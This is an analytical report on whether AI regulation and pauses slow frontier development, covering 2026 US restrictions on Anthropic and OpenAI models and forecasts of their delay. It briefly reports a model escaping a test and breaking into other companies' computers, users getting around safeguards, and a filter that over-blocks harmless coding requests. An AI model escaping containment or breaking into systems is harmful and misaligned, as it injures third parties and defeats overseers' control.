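Some crop research laboratories did leave Europe. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and very few for planting after that. The German chemical company BASF waited more than a decade for permission to grow a modified potato. In 2012 it moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

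BASF continued much of its research in America, so that work wasn't lost. But the company stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, and nobody in North Carolina had much reason to take over those projects.

Regulation was only one cause. Many European shoppers also didn't want modified food, and supermarkets had been removing it from their shelves. The contrast with drugs still makes sense, because an American drug company could expect to sell at home eventually if its trials went well. A European crop company had little hope of that, so it had less reason to stay.

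### Rules that follow the customer

Moving abroad doesn't help a company escape a rule that applies to everything it sells in a country, wherever it makes the product. ICCT's *International Competitiveness and the Auto Industry* (2017) accepts that rules on manufacturing may drive companies abroad. But a carmaker that moves its factory from Germany to Morocco still has to meet European exhaust limits on every car it sells in Europe.

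If a market is large enough, its rules can spread to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU. The FDA had a similar influence after 1962, since foreign drug companies ran the tests it required so they could sell to American patients. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat meant for American farmers, partly because buyers in Europe and Japan had said they wouldn't take it.

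Whether an AI rule spreads depends on how much a separate version costs. A developer can easily add a warning label for European users only. But if Europe banned certain material from the training data, the developer would have to train a second model for Europe or use the European version everywhere. A rule about training is therefore more likely to spread, and to slow development worldwide, than a rule about the finished product.

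### Late launches in Europe

So far AI companies have mostly responded to European rules by releasing products later in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later. Meta released its assistant in the EU about eighteen months after releasing it in the United States.

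Europe's safety rules for general-purpose models can't have caused these delays by taking effect, because they didn't apply until August 2025. The companies mainly blamed privacy law or, in Apple's case, a competition law. (They also had an interest in making the rules look bad.)

Europeans lost some months of use to these delays, but the delays did very little to slow research. The model in the earlier example earns $100 million a month for nine months. If a fifth of the profit comes from Europe and rivals don't have to wait, a three-month delay there costs the developer $60 million, compared with $300 million for a delay in every market. The developer can keep training its next model during the delay.

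Restricting AI development in one country would give companies a much stronger reason to leave. A developer can copy a finished model to another country in hours and use it for research there. Training the next model abroad is harder, because it takes a huge number of chips and data centres take years to build. The restriction could also cover any company based in the country, wherever it keeps its chips. A company would then have to move its headquarters, and probably many of its researchers, to avoid it.

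### Would American rules hand the lead to China?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI will keep advancing whatever Western governments do. It thinks American regulation would most likely put the United States at a disadvantage against China. It adds that regulation can't stop people from downloading and using free, high-quality models.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri calls giving up safety rules to gain a lead in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails to achieve its own aims. He argues that AI capabilities spread so fast that the lead would last only a few months, and that good rules often help innovation. He also argues that a race without rules makes every country less safe, because adversaries and criminals gain dangerous capabilities too.

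The Cato Institute's argument works only if a rule slows American developers noticeably and China can use the time. The state laws cost too little to slow developers that much, though a long delay would. China's main weakness is computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, and a Chinese developer could combine several, but it suggests that China couldn't immediately take the lead in frontier AI if American companies paused.

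The best Chinese models are some months behind the American leaders. If a rule stopped American frontier research for k months, the lead would shrink by

f × k

where f is the speed of Chinese progress as a share of the usual American speed. Suppose the lead is eight months and the pause lasts three. If China advances at full American speed, the lead falls to five months. If it advances at half that speed, the lead falls to six and a half. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so f might drop during a long pause as they ran out of things to copy.

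A rule that delays every generation of models threatens the American lead more than a single pause does. In the earlier example, barring internal use for three months delayed each new model by a month and a half if the previous one doubled the speed of research. If China kept up the pace America had before the rule, an eight-month lead would disappear after five or six generations. A release restriction wouldn't close the research gap this way as long as investors kept funding the research, but Chinese companies could win customers who didn't want to wait, including Americans who download their open models.

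China also regulates AI, and its rules include a form of approval before release. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the government first. Officials check mainly for banned political content, and the rules exempt research that companies don't offer to the public. Chinese developers are still the closest rivals to American ones, which counts against the idea that any approval rule makes a country fall behind. It doesn't show that a demanding safety review would be harmless.

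Abiri's case has weak points too. By his figures, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are from early 2025, though, and China still hasn't caught up. He also cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review as evidence that regulation does little harm to competitiveness. The review mostly covers factories with compliance costs of around 1 percent of revenue, and a long wait for approval could cost an AI developer far more than that.

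His point about short leads also counts against his own argument. If the United States is only months ahead, a delay of a few months could use up most of the lead. That would matter little if rivals soon copy everything anyway, but it could matter a great deal if the first company to automate most of its research then gets further ahead of the rest.

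## What restrictions on frontier AI have done so far

Until June 2026, American and European governments had done little to hold back frontier AI beyond requiring developers to test their models and disclose the risks. Over the next six months, the US government mainly restricted release, holding back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the two companies mainly restricted development by pausing some of their own training. Most of the restrictions followed security failures in which people got around a model's safeguards, or a model escaped from a test and broke into other companies' computers.

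### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version (Fortune, 2026).

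The order relied on export controls, which let the government require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. It was the first known American use of these powers against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Giving access to a foreigner who is in the United States can also count as an export, so the order covered foreign customers living there and Anthropic's foreign employees.

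According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order didn't require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. They had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it.

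Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. News reports of the suspension's length range from two to three weeks. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days by Anthropic's dates.

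The suspension mainly restricted release, but it also restricted development a little, because Anthropic's foreign researchers couldn't use the company's best model in their work. The order left American employees free to use it, but Anthropic didn't say in its account whether they did or how much research the company lost.

Some effects outlasted the suspension. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported way around the safeguards more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to let the government test its most advanced models before releasing them widely. If officials test every major model, those reviews could eventually delay Anthropic more than the suspension did.

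### GPT-5.6 in stages

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers because officials had decided its capabilities were similar to those that led to the Anthropic order.

The legal basis for restricting OpenAI's model is unclear. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government "asked" OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) calls the limited release a "government-mandated preview". Perhaps it was a request that OpenAI felt unable to refuse after what had just happened to Anthropic.

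The exact length of the delay is also unclear, but it was probably weeks rather than months, since the limits were in place by July 1 and the wider release came later that month. The delay came at about the same time as the suspension of Fable 5, and that timing must have reduced the cost to both companies. In the earlier example of a model that sells for nine months, a delay costs the developer much less if its rivals have to wait too.

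OpenAI continued its internal research. In July it disclosed that it had been testing a research model that was more capable than GPT-5.6 and that it had never planned to release.

### Pauses that the developers chose

After that research model was involved in a break-in at another company, OpenAI deactivated it and cut off its researchers' access. Sam Altman said the incident had also forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). Altman may have meant that pause or an earlier one.

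The autumn pause was broader. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When it resumed, it no longer gave models live internet access during frontier training. It also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Unlike the 11-day pause, these reviews recur with every new model.

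In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

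Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during those two weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

### How six weeks can become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

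The estimate comes from a computer model of a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research produces better AI. Its inputs include how much computing power developers have and how much an AI system of a given ability speeds up their work. Nobody knows these numbers well, so the forecasters try many combinations and report the middle result. They estimate a restriction's effect by comparing when AI reaches a milestone with the restriction and without it.

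A six-week delay to a training run can set Anthropic back just a few days, because its researchers keep running small experiments in the meantime. A run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so delaying one doesn't affect most research. The researchers mainly lose six weeks of help from the new model.

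The formula given earlier for a ban on internal use shows roughly how this works. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the current one does, getting it 42 days late costs

42 × (1 − 1/s) days

If the new model makes research 6 percent faster, the loss is about 2.4 days, which is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate. If it makes research 50 percent faster, the loss is 14 days. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much more each new model speeds up research than the last one did, and outsiders have little data on that.

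Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The estimate also covers only the training delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could easily slow the company more. But if another developer reaches the dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay may not postpone them at all.

The AI Futures Project also has a reason to find small measures inadequate. It wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But it estimates much longer delays from other restrictions, including a cap on computing that Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

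| Restriction | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | about 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| The same 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
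| The same 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 15 percent cap on the share of computing used for capabilities | about a year | rapid self-improvement by AI |

A two-week wait for every new model delays progress more than a one-time six-week postponement. The cap has the largest effect because it restricts the experiments themselves.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because developers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results are not independent evidence, since any mistake in the AI Futures Project's model would affect them too. But both delays are far shorter than the extra "year or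 two" that Amodei had hoped slower development might provide.

Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that AI systems improving their successors would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, six of them would add only 84 days.

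Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be right even if the AI Futures Project is correct that Anthropic's research has fallen only a few days behind, since the next Claude model may still reach customers six weeks late and lose sales to a rival.

### Faster progress during the restrictions

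OpenAI and Anthropic were still replacing their best models within about six months, as they had before the restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July, QbitAI reported a benchmark record for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November. Anthropic went from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 on November 9. Release dates are a crude measure of progress, though, because a company can call a small improvement a new model.

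The Epoch Capabilities Index is better for this purpose because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score a week later.

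Progress had also sped up before the restrictions began. An earlier Epoch AI study found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of models trained to reason at length before answering. More recently, OpenAI published the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The paper places the change in February, four months before the government suspended Fable 5.

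Fast AI progress probably leads to restrictions more than the reverse, so a simple comparison of the first half of 2026 with the second is weak evidence that restrictions speed up AI. Governments and companies restrict models when they are worried about them, and they worry more when models improve quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for example, Amodei gave the very fast progress since about the summer as a reason to slow down.

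There is no good control group for measuring the effects of these restrictions, because only about five companies develop frontier AI and a pause at one affects the others.

The restrictions were also too short to show up in the index. The top score rises by 14 points a year, or about 0.04 points a day. The next table shows how much lower the top score would be if each restriction had stopped all frontier progress at every company for as long as it lasted.

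| Restriction | Length | Points lost if all progress stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days | 0.7 |
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's pause of frontier training and evaluation | 11 days | 0.4 |
| Anthropic's training delay | at least 6 weeks | 1.6 |

The real effects must have been much smaller, since none of these restrictions stopped all progress even at one company. Nobody could detect a half-point effect in a series where the latest record beat the previous one by five points. The spacing of the scores also depends on how Epoch AI combines the benchmarks.

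Some of the effects haven't had time to appear. Anthropic's next model will start pretraining in January 2027, so no model released in 2026 can show the effect of the delay. The evidence so far rules out a large, immediate slowdown, but it doesn't show that the restrictions had no effect or that a year-long restriction would have none.

Developers could answer the question better from their own records, for example by comparing how many experiments they ran each week before and during a pause. The audited reports on computing use that Larsen and Dean propose would give outsiders some of the same information.

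### What the lab employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

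Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind. Judging by LinkedIn profiles, the signers made up nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff but only about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. They therefore may not represent their colleagues, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

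They also disagreed about how urgent a slowdown was. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies must coordinate to slow down. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to become permanent.

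Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signers, has since proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, another signer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

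Developers could also cheat on a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would seem weaker than it was. They still think such limits would be better than nothing.

### Critics of a slowdown set by government

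In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) argued that AI leaders should look for solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians. The signers answer that competition prevents any company from slowing down much on its own. The events of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI and Anthropic paused without a law, but only for weeks, and Anthropic kept most of its research going.

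Other critics fear that a pause would be hard to reverse. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause a long slump in AI development. This is a serious objection to stopping for years, because frontier developers get most of their cash from outside investors. It is much less convincing for a few weeks, when developers are still paying for computing they can't cancel and still have older models to sell. (Many critics also worry about losing ground to China.)

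DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose founder sits on Amazon's board, doubts that governments should intervene in model releases, partly because a few large companies might control which models get through. It adds that if governments do intervene, companies need to know in advance what standard they must meet. The suspension of Fable 5 supports that complaint. Anthropic withdrew its newest product three days after launch because of an order under a power the government was not known to have used before on a particular frontier model. Even companies that want strict rules would find that hard to plan for, and Anthropic itself asked for a "durable, transparent process" on the day the government lifted the controls.
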